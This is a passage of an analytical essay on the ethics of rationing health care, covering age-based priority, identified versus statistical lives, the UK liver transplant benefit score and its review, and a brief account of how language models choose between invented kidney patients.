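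These arguments explain the rising part of the complete-lives curve better than an appeal to years lived, which would put infants first. But investment varies widely among people of the same age. D might be about to finish a life's work while A has no particular plans. A hospital that assessed each patient's investment would soon be ranking patients by ambition or social worth. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel avoid this by using the typical investment at each age, but this overlooks people like D.

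None of these arguments helps much in choosing between two patients of the same age. Harris would toss a coin, and the complete-lives system would use prognosis first and then a lottery. Williams's version can distinguish between the patients only if one has had, or can expect, worse health than the other. An allocation system therefore needs at least one other principle, however it treats age.

### Youth itself, or youth as a sign of benefit

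Surveys suggest that many people value youth for both reasons. Oedingen, Bartling and colleagues (2020), in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor organs for transplantation*, held six focus groups in Hannover with a total of 31 people. Participants accepted youth as a sign that a patient would benefit more from an organ, but did not want age to count in itself. Some also wanted to put children and adolescents first because they had had less life. Many found it hard to say which ages should have priority.

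Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two reasons in a larger study, *Which factors should be included in triage?*, which surveyed 763 people in the United Kingdom about patients competing for one ventilator. When the patients differed substantially in age, 71–79% of respondents chose the younger one, even though they were told that both had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy. More chose the younger patient when told that the older one was less likely to survive. So benefit matters to people, but most respondents preferred the younger patient even when the benefit was equal. Some may not have believed that an 82-year-old and a 55-year-old could have the same life expectancy.

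We can't tell from the ages in that survey which version of fair innings people hold. The three pairs with a large age gap were 82 and 55, 82 and 66, and 71 and 55. Each pair has one person over 70 and one under, so the answers fit both Harris's threshold and Williams's gradual weights. For patients aged 72 and 71, 65% of respondents chose to toss a coin, which also fits both.

Davies cites an older survey in which 80% chose a 35-year-old over a 60-year-old. That result counts against a strict threshold of 70, since both patients were below it. In the same survey, 94% chose a 5-year-old over a 70-year-old, but Davies points out that people could have made this choice either to favour the young or to hold back the old. The British focus groups in *Valuing child and adolescent health* had mixed views about choosing between children and adults, but were much more willing to put younger people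 ahead of those aged 70 or 80. This suggests that the public may prefer the policy Davies rejects to the one he finds more defensible.

The largest dataset comes from the Moral Machine experiment, which collected about 40 million answers on whom a driverless car should spare. Savulescu reports that sparing the young was the third strongest preference worldwide, after sparing humans over animals and sparing more people over fewer, but that some East Asian societies did not share it. Language models also tend to choose younger patients. Harris dismissed the experiment as useless for policy because a preference isn't a justification. He is right that a majority can be wrong, but a health service that relies on voluntary organ donors still has a practical reason to know what donors think is fair.

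### What American law allows

In the United States, the Age Discrimination Act of 1975 bans age discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, which include most hospitals. However, laws can reserve benefits for an age group, and a programme may take age into account when this is necessary for its normal operation or for an objective set by statute. Federal regulations allow a programme to do this only if age stands in for another characteristic that the programme must measure but cannot practicably measure in each individual.

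Age is easier to defend as one input to a survival forecast than as a record of how much life someone has had. In *Evaluating the Legality of Age-based Criteria in Health Care*, Persad (2019) describes a 2011 proposal to give kidneys from younger donors to younger recipients. Supporters argued that the existing policy wasted years of life. The policy that took effect in 2014 instead gave the best kidneys to the patients with the longest estimated survival after a transplant, and age was one of four inputs to that estimate.

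Leaving age out of the rules may not keep it out of decisions. During the pandemic, many people in the United Kingdom thought an age limit for ventilators would break discrimination law, though others disagreed. Doctors instead considered frailty, which Savulescu regards as a proxy for the chance, length and quality of survival. *Age and grit in prioritising intensive care* describes a study of intensive care in which age in years was the only significant factor associated with refusing to admit a patient. Age in years was only moderately correlated with biological age, so doctors were not just responding to frailty.

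### Better evidence about age

Researchers could test how well age tracks lifetime health by estimating, for example, how many patients over 70 have had fewer QALYs than a typical 50-year-old. If there are very few, Davies's objection affects few people, and a hospital might handle them as exceptions. If there are many, an age limit is a poor way to apply the fair-innings principle.

Surveys could also compare more informative ages. Davies recommends testing a cut-off by comparing patients just above it with patients just below. Comparing a 25-year-old with a 45-year-old, and a 75-year-old with a 90-year-old, would show whether people care about age differences on the same side of 70. To measure how much people care, Williams suggests asking them to choose between two more years for everybody and a larger gain for a shorter-lived group alone, much like the trade-offs in the severity surveys.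 Researchers would shrink the larger gain until respondents changed their minds, and Williams would base policy on the median answer.

That would give a designer a defensible value for γ, but only if years already lived should count at all. Harris's patient with six months left can accept every survey result and still deny that having lived a long time weakens her claim to those months. To answer her, supporters of a fair-innings rule have to show why a benefit she has already used up should count against her now.

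## Does a known person count for more than a statistical one?

Harris's patient can tell the hospital what another six months would mean to her, but nobody can do that for the people a vaccination programme would save, because nobody knows who they are. The economist Thomas Schelling described the difference in 1968. He said that many strangers will send small donations if a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, but hardly anyone will give money if Massachusetts hospitals will get worse without a sales tax and slightly more patients will die as a result.

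The girl is an identified life, a known person who will die without help. The hospital patients are statistical lives, expected deaths among many people who each face a small risk. Economists value statistical lives by looking at what people would pay to reduce their own risks. If 10,000 people would each pay £200 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death. The method does not work for the girl, because her family would presumably pay everything they have.

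The bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the term "rule of rescue" in 1986. *The rule of rescue* (2003) describes it as an imperative people feel to rescue identifiable individuals from avoidable death, and discusses its conflict with cost-effectiveness analysis. A health service that follows the rule will pay more to save a known patient than to prevent the death of an unknown one. The physician David Hadorn thought the rule explained why people rejected Oregon's first priority list, which ranked some minor treatments above life-saving ones.

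### What the experiments found

*Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) lists four differences between known victims and statistical ones, any of which could explain why people respond more strongly to known victims. We usually have vivid details about them. They are certain to die without help. They make up the whole group at risk, whereas the people who will die in plane crashes this year are a tiny fraction of those who fly. And we decide whether to help them after something has gone wrong rather than before.

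The researchers tested each difference separately on 127 people, most of them students. Of these, 86 rated the importance of various rescues one at a time, without knowing which scenarios the researchers would compare.

| Feature tested | Rated the rescue with this feature higher | Rated the other rescue higher | Rated both the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid details about the victim | 8 | 13 | 64 |
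| Deaths certain without help | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| Victims are everyone at risk | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Help comes after exposure to the danger | 12 | 24 | 50 |

People gave an injured young secretary on her way to see her parents no more priority than an anonymous casualty. They cared much more about what share of the group at risk would be saved. They preferred preventing all 25 yearly deaths at one road interchange to preventing 25 of the 50,000 on American roads. Another 41 participants saw the two scenarios side by side, and 21 still chose the interchange, while 3 chose the national programme. The preference for preventing certain deaths largely disappeared in this direct comparison.

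Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, tested whether people give more to a victim who has already been picked, even if they learn nothing about who it is. In a laboratory study of 76 students, everyone started with $10 and half then lost it by drawing a card. Those who kept their money could share it with one of the losers. They gave $3.42 on average if they had already drawn the loser's number, and $2.12 if they were about to draw it. In a field study, 234 people in Pittsburgh could give some of the $5 they had just earned to a housing charity. They gave an average of $2.93 if the charity had already chosen which of four families would get the house, and $2.33 if it had yet to choose. The difference was about 0.6 of a standard deviation in the laboratory and about a quarter of one in the field, where it only just reached statistical significance.

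A photograph seemed to increase what people would give, but only for a single victim. In *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) asked 247 students in Jerusalem what they would give towards an expensive drug for one sick child or for eight. Without any details, they offered an average of 47 shekels for the single child and 44 for the eight. With ages, names and photographs, they offered 84 for the single child and 43 for the eight. However, each of the study's eight versions had only about 30 respondents, and the averages were erratic, with only 26 shekels offered for a single child described just as a two-year-old.

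In the best-known experiments in this field, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) reported in *Sympathy and callousness* that people gave more to one named, hungry child than in response to statistics about hunger. Teaching people about this bias made them less generous to the child without making them more generous to everyone else. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists a failed attempt by Maier and colleagues to reproduce the effect. In their data, whether the victim was identified explained none of the variation in donations, and the margin of error allowed for at most 0.3%. Another team repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with 1,835 Americans. Neither a photograph nor the number of children made a clear difference to hypothetical donations, but the researchers capped these at $5 and many people offered the maximum.

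Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which accounts for 0.25 per cent of the variation in helping. They found the effect reliable mainly when there was a single victim, or when a study had features such as a request for money and a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for their situation. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies and allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002.

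These were mostly studies of charity. Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, asked 9,187 people about medical projects across ten studies. When two projects would each treat three patients, 73% of respondents in a study about childhood cancer and 65% in a study about COVID-19 chose identified patients over unidentified ones. But when the choice was between one identified patient and three unidentified ones, only 13% in each study chose the identified patient.

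Erlandsson found two stronger preferences. On a scale out of 100, people rated a project that would treat all 6 patients in need at 79, while others rated a project that would treat 6 of 100 patients at 44. When respondents had to choose between helping four patients now and six in a year, 80% chose the four. The evidence therefore no longer supports the claim that a name and a face reliably make people more generous. There is better evidence that people prefer to help a large share of those in danger, and to help people who are ill today. A patient on a waiting list is usually known, at high risk and already ill, so public sympathy for her doesn't show that being known is the reason for it.

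### Prospects or outcomes

There may still be a good reason to favour known people, whatever donors do. Suppose a known person will die at 30 without the health service's help and live to 70 with it. The same money could protect 1,100 other people, each of whom has a 0.1% risk of dying at 30 and will otherwise live to 70. Everyone is in full health, so each year of life is one QALY. Protecting the group prevents 1.1 expected deaths and adds 44 expected years, compared with 40 for the known person, so a utilitarian would protect the group.

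A prioritarian needs to decide when to apply the extra weight for the worse off. With the square root as the priority function, saving the known person is worth

√70 − √30 ≈ 2.89.

Ex post judgement looks at how people could end up, values each outcome, and only then allows for its probability. A death at 30 is equally bad whoever suffers it, so protecting the group is worth

1,100 × 0.001 × (√70 − √30) ≈ 3.18.

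Ex ante judgement looks at people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Without protection, each member of the group can expect 0.999 × 70 + 0.001 × 30 = 69.96 years. Protecting the group is then worth

1,100 × (√70 − √69.96) ≈ 2.63.

Ex ante judgement favours the known person, because each member of the group looks like a well-off person who stands to gain about two weeks. Ex post judgement favours the group, because one or more of its members will probably be as badly off as the known person. A utilitarian gets the same answer from both methods, because utilitarianism gives a two-week gain the same value however well off the recipient is.

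The gap widens as inequality aversion increases. Ex post, the group takes priority once it has more than 1,000 members, whatever the value of γ. The next table shows how large the group must be to take priority ex ante.

| γ | Group size at which ex ante judgement switches to the group | Expected deaths in a group of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | about 1,210 | 1.2 |
| 1 | about 1,480 | 1.5 |
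| 2 | about 2,330 | 2.3 |

A designer can make this choice without noticing. If a model produces a probability for each possible outcome, the program can average the outcomes and then take the square root (ex ante), or take the square root of each outcome and then average (ex post).

### Concentrated risk and the strongest complaint

The philosopher Norman Daniels compares a known victim with statistical ones. Alice will die unless she takes all five of the available tablets. Five other people have been exposed to the disease, and one of them will die unless each takes a tablet. The expected number of deaths is the same either way, but Alice bears the whole risk and the others have a 20% risk each. Some people think this gives Alice a stronger claim, because nobody else stands to lose nearly as much. Others think one death is as bad as another. Daniels concludes that reasonable people can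 disagree about how much concentration of risk should count.

Johann Frick gives a fuller defence of Alice's side in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He uses Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection, but judges each person's objection by that person's prospects. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would protect 99.9% of them completely and fail in the remaining 1,000, who would die. If doctors know which children the second vaccine will fail, those children have a decisive objection to it. If nobody knows, each child faces a 0.1% risk of death instead of certain paralysis, and a parent who cared only about her own child would choose the second vaccine. Frick thinks we should use it in that case, even though 1,000 children would still die.

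This ex ante contractualism also explains why Jones, already trapped in the transmitter room, can object to waiting for the match to end, even if every fan would have accepted a tiny risk of being in his place. The view permits air travel and building work. A strict ex post version might forbid them, because somebody will eventually die and have a stronger complaint than any passenger who gets home sooner by flying.

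Caspar Hare points out another difference: when a programme slightly reduces a risk for many people, there may be no fact about which of them would have died without it. If a city improves its air and deaths fall by ten, perhaps nobody can truthfully say that they owe their life to the change. The known person, by contrast, can say exactly what she lost because of the decision. But it would be strange if this made preventing the ten deaths much less important, since there would still be ten fewer deaths.

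### Someone will die

Michael Otsuka argues against discounting a death because we don't know whose it will be. If it is certain that one of Alice's five rivals will die, that person stands to lose as much as Alice does, and their complaint is no weaker just because we can't yet name them.

The case for the known person also depends on how we draw the group. Jenni and Loewenstein see little reason to treat the following two diseases differently. Only a tenth of the population is susceptible to the first, but it kills all of them. Everyone is susceptible to the second, and it kills a tenth of them. Someone who gives priority to concentrated risks can answer that only individual risks matter, not the size of an arbitrary group. But individual risks also depend on what we know. If no test can identify the people susceptible to the first disease, everyone faces a 10% risk from either one.

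A view that considers only the strongest individual complaint has more trouble when the numbers are large. Suppose a million people, rather than 1,100, face the 0.1% risk. Protecting them would prevent about 1,000 deaths, but each person's complaint still concerns an expected loss of about two weeks, compared with the known person's 40 years. On the limited-aggregation view, complaints that small are irrelevant, so the health service should save the known person and let about 1,000 others die. Frick avoids this conclusion by treating justifiability to each person as only one part of morality, which total benefit can outweigh. Ex ante prioritarianism also avoids it, because it adds up small gains and so favors protecting the million. Both approaches give the known person limited extra weight, but not absolute priority.

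A drawback of ex post judgement is that it can override what everyone would choose for themselves. In the vaccine case, this may mean paralysing one leg of every child to avoid 1,000 deaths, though every parent would refuse. A health service that acts on people's behalf would need a very good reason to do this.

### When a rule meets a waiting list

An allocation rule written in advance applies to statistical people, because those who write it don't know who will need a liver next year, and neither do the future patients. When a hospital applies the rule, it has a list of names. Someone who judges ex ante, by each person's prospects, can therefore approve the rule when it is written and then recommend breaking it once the patients are known.

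A health service covers 10,000 people aged 30, all of whom would normally live to 70. During the year, 10 of them will develop a fatal disease that doctors can cure, and 11 others will die of an infection unless the service vaccinates everybody. It can afford only the cure or the vaccine. In January, the vaccine reduces each person's risk of death by 0.11 percentage points and the cure reduces it by 0.10, so everyone prefers the vaccine. By June, the 10 patients have fallen ill and the service has not yet spent the money. With square-root weights, curing them is worth about 28.9 ex ante, and vaccinating the other 9,990 people is worth about 26.3. The cure is now better ex ante, but the vaccine is better ex post in both months because 11 deaths are worse than 10.

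Frick doesn't think it is enough for the service to reply to the 10 patients that they would have agreed to the vaccine in January. Under his decomposition test, a policy with several stages has to be justifiable to each person at every stage, so the fact that everyone accepted a lottery doesn't justify sacrificing the loser. This protects known patients from bargains made on their behalf. But it also makes prevention hard to fund, because patients who are already ill could claim the money at any time before the service spends it.

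*Decide As You Would With Full Information!* (Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, 2013) offers a way to settle the conflict. If we know we would make a certain choice once we had all the facts, whatever they turned out to be, we should make it now. In June, a fully informed service would have 11 names on one side and 10 on the other. On most views it would save the 11, and not knowing the names is a poor reason to choose differently.

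The argument is less useful for the 1,100 people who each face a 0.1% risk. If their risks are independent, there is a 33% chance that none of them would die, a 37% chance that one would, and a 30% chance that two or more would. A fully informed service would protect the group in only 30% of cases, and would be indifferent when exactly one person would die. Ex post judgement still favours the group because several people might die, but protecting the group may save nobody.

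Better prediction can also turn statistical people into known ones. Suppose 1.1 deaths are expected among the 1,100 people because some have an undetected heart defect, and a model gradually gets better at identifying who is at risk. The known person's claim stays at 2.89 as the model improves.

| What the model can tell | Value of protecting the group, ex ante | Value of protecting the group, ex post |
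|---|---|---|
| All 1,100 have a 0.1% risk | 2.63 | 3.18 |
| 110 have a 1% risk, the rest none | 2.63 | 3.18 |
| 11 have a 10% risk, the rest none | 2.67 | 3.18 |
| 2 have a 55% risk, the rest none | 2.88 | 3.18 |
| 1 will certainly die, 1 has a 10% risk, the rest none | 3.13 | 3.18 |

Ex ante judgement chooses the known person in every row but the last, although the condition of everyone's heart is the same throughout. A hospital that used it could also change its decisions by buying a better model, or by declining to run the one it had. Defenders can reply that we always have to act on the evidence we have, and that a person's claim becomes stronger when we learn that she will die. This reply is more convincing for a genuine discovery than for information a hospital could easily have obtained. When deaths depend on future accidents, no model can identify who would die if, as Hare suggests,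 there is not yet any fact about who that would be.

Most medical software falls between the first row and the last. A risk score gives people risks of 2%, 15% or 60% rather than sorting them into known and statistical lives. A rule of rescue for such a system would need a cut-off, and a patient just below it could reasonably ask why her death would matter less. The ex ante formula avoids a cut-off by raising a person's claim gradually with her risk. Ex post judgement gives no extra weight to certainty, so it counts a 60% risk of a given death exactly four times as much as a 15% risk.

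### NICE's answer

NICE makes rules for groups, but newspapers sometimes name the patients who lose out. NICE put this problem to its Citizens Council, a panel of members of the public. Most members thought NICE should be able to make exceptions for people in desperate circumstances (*Rule of rescue*, 2006). *NICE's social value judgements about equity in health* explains that the Council's views are one influence among several, and that the values in NICE's decisions are ultimately those its board endorses.

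NICE did not adopt the rule of rescue. Its 2008 guidelines on social value judgements pointed out that paying for a rescue can deprive other people of care. Many of those people are anonymous, some are not yet ill, and they may have nobody to argue for them. NICE replaced the guidelines in 2020 and now aims, according to *Our principles*, to balance overall benefit against fairness and respect for individual choice. Australia's drug-funding committee does recognise a rule of rescue for severe conditions with very few patients and no alternative treatment, and the rule applies even if nobody knows who those patients are.

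NICE's severity modifier nevertheless gives extra weight to concentrated risk. It is based on the shortfall of the patients who would receive a treatment, so a drug for dying people can get a weight of 1.7, while a preventive drug for people who each face a small risk gets a weight of 1. In our example, the known person would lose all her remaining years without help, and each member of the group would lose 0.1% of theirs on average. Under NICE's weights, ignoring discounting, her 40 years would count as 68 and the group's 44 would remain 44. She would get the same weight if nobody knew her name, as long as doctors could tell which patients had her condition.

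## The United Kingdom's liver score and its review

In the United Kingdom, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, decides which patient gets a particular donor liver. NICE's weights don't determine this choice. In March 2025 there were 781 patients on the body's liver list. Since March 2018 it has offered most livers from brain-dead donors according to a transplant benefit score, which is the time a patient can expect to live with the liver on offer minus the time they can expect to live without a transplant.

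Until then, livers went to transplant centres by geographic zone, and doctors at each centre chose a patient according to need. A working group began to compare alternatives in November 2013. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), its task was to recommend the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. If officials had measured survival from the operation instead, a scheme could have improved its results by choosing healthier patients and leaving out those who died waiting.

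The methods compared included ranking patients by need (how soon they would die without a transplant), by utility (how long they would live with one) and by benefit (the difference between the two). *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most life-years. The designers had the broadly utilitarian aims of reducing deaths and increasing life-years.

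### How the score picks a patient

A liver from a brain-dead adult goes first to patients on a "super-urgent" list, and then to several small groups, such as people who also need a heart or lungs. If nobody in these groups takes it, a program chooses at random between two other groups. It offers the liver to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer 90% of the time, in order of their scores, and to patients with "variant syndromes" 10% of the time, in order of waiting time. The second group includes people with unbearable itching, who may be miserable without being close to death. The scheme bases this group's chance on its share of new registrations instead of comparing its members' benefit with everybody else's.

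*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes the two statistical models behind the score. M1 predicts survival on the waiting list, and M2 predicts survival after a transplant. Each has one version for patients with liver cancer and another for everyone else. The original models used 21 facts about the patient, including age, type of disease, blood results and the size of any tumour, and seven about the donor, such as age, cause of death and diabetes. The policy that took effect in October 2025 lists 16 facts about the patient and six about the donor. M2 depends on the donor, so the same patients can rank in a different order for the next liver.

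The score only partly determines who gets a transplant. Surgeons can decline an offer, and livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a local centre, which chooses the recipient itself. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that from March 2018 to September 2025 the program sent 4,419 livers to the ranked list, and surgeons transplanted 2,389 of them into patients the program had named. These were a little over a third of all liver transplants from deceased donors, although the count leaves out several months in 2020 when centres could choose any urgent patient.

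### What a five-year horizon does

The models look only five years ahead. If T₁ is how many years a patient will live with the liver and T₀ how many without it, the score is in effect

E[min(T₁, 5)] − E[min(T₀, 5)],

where E is the expected value. The sixth year and all later years count for nothing. The developers chose five years because they had data for that long but not for longer, as AI Snake Oil reports.

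Our four candidates will all die immediately without treatment, so T₀ is zero. Each would live at least five years with treatment. The table shows the life-years each would gain under different horizons.

| Candidate | 5-year horizon | 10-year horizon | 15-year horizon | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| D | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

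With a five-year horizon they all tie, and the official tie-break rule would give the treatment to whoever has the lowest registration number. C ranks first only when the horizon is longer than 14 years.

A short horizon can reverse the ranking of patients, as well as create ties, when they would survive for different lengths of time without a transplant. Suppose a woman of 30 would live 3 years without a new liver and 40 with one, while a man of 65 would live 1 year without it and 12 with it. She would gain 37 years and he would gain 11. But if only the first five years count, she gains 2 and he gains 4, so he ranks first. He still ranks first with a ten-year horizon, because he gains 9 years and she gains 7. She ranks first only if the horizon is longer than 14 years.

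This happens because both patients would survive the whole five years with a transplant. The first half of the formula is then the same for both, so the ranking depends entirely on who would die sooner without a transplant. For most groups of real patients, AI Snake Oil puts expected survival with a transplant at about 4.5 of the five years, so the score mainly measures need. A formula meant to maximise life-years therefore works much like a sickest-first rule, which Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues describe as prioritarian.

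The formula gives a narrow kind of priority, based only on how soon patients will die and not on how much life or health they have already had. It also matches the sufficientarian shortfall rule, with five more years of life as the threshold. That threshold came from the length of the designers' records. They didn't argue that five more years are enough, which would be hard to defend for a 30-year-old.

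A longer horizon would not necessarily put the youngest first. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares survival over a longer period between patients who received a liver and patients who did not. The average gain in survival was 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69, and 3.7 for older patients. The youngest gained less than the middle-aged because they survived longer without a transplant. These averages also have a time limit, so they miss some of what young patients gain, but they suggest that extending the horizon modestly would narrow the difference between age groups rather than reverse it.

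### Deaths on the waiting list

Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years. Survival from registration improved, and survival after a transplant did not worsen. By these measures, the scheme did what its designers wanted.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the score, because livers became available nationally at the same time. That change would have helped very sick patients in regions with few donors under almost any ranking. Deaths on the list were also falling before the launch. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper from May 2020, found that survival on the list had improved for most liver diseases among patients who registered between 2010 and 2016.

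Later results are more mixed. In the ninety-month review, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% in the years before the scheme and has ranged from 6% to 12% since. Within two years of joining, it was 12% to 14% before and 9% to 14% since. The best years were clearly better than any before 2018, but the worst were not, and the period includes the pandemic. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

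### A model that treated cancer as good news

The fall in deaths did not help everyone equally. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) found that patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years. They were 58% more likely than patients with chronic liver disease alone to leave the waiting list because they had died or deteriorated.

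To find out why, the researchers simulated patients with chronic liver disease and then added cancer to their records without changing anything else. This lowered the patients' chance of an offer. M1 predicted that a patient would survive longer without a transplant if they also had cancer, with an effect of roughly twofold for a small tumour and 1.5-fold for a large one.

AI Snake Oil suggests a plausible explanation. The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer, and those with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could describe its own group reasonably well and still produce absurd results when the scheme compared patients across the two. Detecting this took a simulation that moved the same patient from one model to the other, because the problem wasn't visible in either model's coefficients alone.

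The scheme's monitoring committee was already worried about how few offers cancer patients received, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which oversees liver policy, agreed to investigate. Statisticians refitted the models to more recent data. Doctors and others in the working group thought the new scores looked right for cancer patients but not for the rest. Fewer people had been dying on the list, which probably made patients without cancer appear safer without a transplant than they were. This is the decision dependency described earlier, in which a list looks safer because its sickest patients receive transplants and leave it.

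New estimates came into use in October 2022, almost three years after the group agreed to look into the matter. In May 2023 officials corrected the score again by no longer counting whether a patient without cancer was in hospital, although this was a statistically significant predictor. In September 2019 an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes had accidentally altered which patients appeared in the liver rankings, but staff removed the untested change after only eight days.

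### Younger patients

The 2022 correction left the five-year horizon in place. In 2024 the same research team modelled the horizon's effect on patients of different ages, using records from 1,808 patients at Scotland's liver transplant unit who were sick enough to join the list. Patients aged 60 or over had the same median severity on three standard scores as patients aged 25 to 49, but their transplant benefit score was nearly twice as high.

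| Median prediction over five years | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant benefit score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost the entire difference comes from the first row. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while their disease was still too mild to qualify for the list, whereas many younger patients had to be extremely ill to score as high. The American and continental European systems that the team examined did not favour older patients in this way.

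The statisticians' 2020 analysis supports this. In their updated data, age was a significant predictor of survival on the list but not after a transplant. If older patients really do die much sooner than younger ones with similar blood results, the score correctly reflected who was in more danger, and its only fault was leaving out what happens after five years. But the score also failed by its own standard if the waiting-list data exaggerate that danger. The researchers suspected that biases in those data and the short follow-up had made the predictions less accurate.

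BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that before the scheme, patients aged 26 to 39 waited an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days. The headline is misleading because the gap had roughly quadrupled, not the wait. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with a liver complication of cystic fibrosis, had been waiting for two years and had moved from Devon to Cambridge to be near the hospital.

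Meredith also struggled to find out how the score worked. According to AI Snake Oil's account of a *Financial Times* investigation, the health service repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it, and her doctors could not override or appeal the score. She learned how age affected her chances from a web calculator built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon on the team that had studied the score. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority. The 2024 study supports a weaker claim, that many younger patients could get priority only when they were close to death.

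Olive McGowan, the chief nurse at NHS Blood and Transplant, told the BBC that the service must stop people dying on the list and give livers to those most in need. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking that the score produces, but it differs from the organisation's website, which says the scheme matches a liver to the patient who will benefit most and should increase the life-years gained. Krishna Menon, the president of the British Transplantation Society, said that an adjustment in favour of one group will disadvantage another, which applies to any reform. Death rates on the list had become equal across age groups under the scheme, according to the researchers' 2024 study. An egalitarian who compares risks of death would welcome that change, while one who compares waiting times would object that young patients wait longer.

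### What patient groups asked for

As early as 2015, a group representing patients told officials that the proposed score understated what younger patients would gain because it counted only five years. The group also said that the score overlooked how a long wait affects a young person's career and family.

Seven patient organisations raised the subject again in April 2025, during a formal review of the scheme. Their statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), received 103 signatures in a week. They asked NHS Blood and Transplant to have the calculation peer reviewed, explain it clearly, and reconsider the weight given to age and the five-year limit. They also asked whether the correction for cancer patients had worked.

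Their request about quality of life went further, because it challenged how the score measures benefit. The score counts days alive, so by this measure someone who would survive five years without a transplant gains nothing from one, however bad those years would be. One patient described waiting more than three years, unable to work or do anything but nap on the sofa. Another, who received a transplant at 27, had made plans to end their life. The groups accepted that fewer people were dying on the waiting list and that it is hard to compare quality of life across diseases.

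### The review's recommendations

NHS Blood and Transplant presented draft recommendations to patients and the public at two webinars on 23 September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, published six days later, describes and responds to them. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors usually diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties, and it had an obvious interest in the outcome. By its account, the review proposed to:

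- replace the score with a simpler one based on need, including quality of life and clinical factors beyond the older British severity score;
- stop using age as an "unadjusted" variable;
- bring cancer and variant syndromes into the same system, with standard extra points for certain diagnoses;
- provide a tool for calculating a patient's priority;
- introduce appeals against a patient's priority.

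A national panel already considered appeals about who could join the list, but patients already on it had no similar way to appeal. PSC Support considers the calculator necessary for any working appeals process, since patients can't challenge a score they have never seen. It also endorsed the proposal for a system that officials can adjust quickly, and complained that some changes officials had already agreed to had still not been made after more than five years.

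The review would move the scheme's stated aim closer to the prioritarian view. The old score ranked patients largely by need because of a limit in its data, whereas the new one would do so deliberately and define need more broadly. Poor quality of life would raise a patient's priority, but counting QALYs can lower the priority of someone with a lasting disability. The two approaches would agree for many liver patients, because a transplant can relieve symptoms as well as extend life, and a utilitarian who counted QALYs would count that relief too.

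With age removed, the score would treat a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old alike if they were equally ill by the new measure, whereas a fair-innings rule might put the younger patient first. If the disputed forecast in M1 is right, and older patients die much sooner than younger ones with the same blood results, more older patients will die on the waiting list under a score that ignores age. Researchers could check this by comparing deaths among older and younger patients with the same severity score in records from before 2018, when centres were choosing patients by need.

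The designers will also have to decide how much expected survival after a transplant should count. A score based only on need could send a liver to someone who would die soon after the operation. If the score includes points for particular diagnoses, someone will have to decide how many to give for years of itching compared with a given risk of death. PSC Support reports that the review found few validated ways of measuring quality of life in these patients.

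By December 2025 the review was complete, Manas (2025) told transplant staff in *Medical Director Bulletin*. Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the studies that revealed how the score treated cancer and age. The announcement gave no starting date. In July 2026 the NHS Blood and Transplant website still described the transplant benefit score as its way of matching livers to patients.

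## What language models do when asked to ration

Researchers found faults in the liver score by entering simulated patients and seeing how it ranked them. They can test a general-purpose language model the same way, even though nobody has given it a formula for choosing between patients. Models tested this way have strong tendencies even when the prompt names no principle. But these change with the task, and a model that ranks patients by age in one format may draw lots or maximise the total in another.

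### One kidney and two patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, to choose between two invented patients at a time, and compared their choices with those of people in earlier studies. In the first test, patients differed in age, drinking before diagnosis, and number of dependent family members. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. Like most people, the models generally chose the younger patient and the lighter drinker. Their choices were less predictable on dependents. Most people preferred the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the one with fewer.

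Answers also varied much more between people than within any one model. People's answers differed from the majority choice in 17.3% of cases, while the models' answers differed from their own usual choice in 0.2% (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) of cases.

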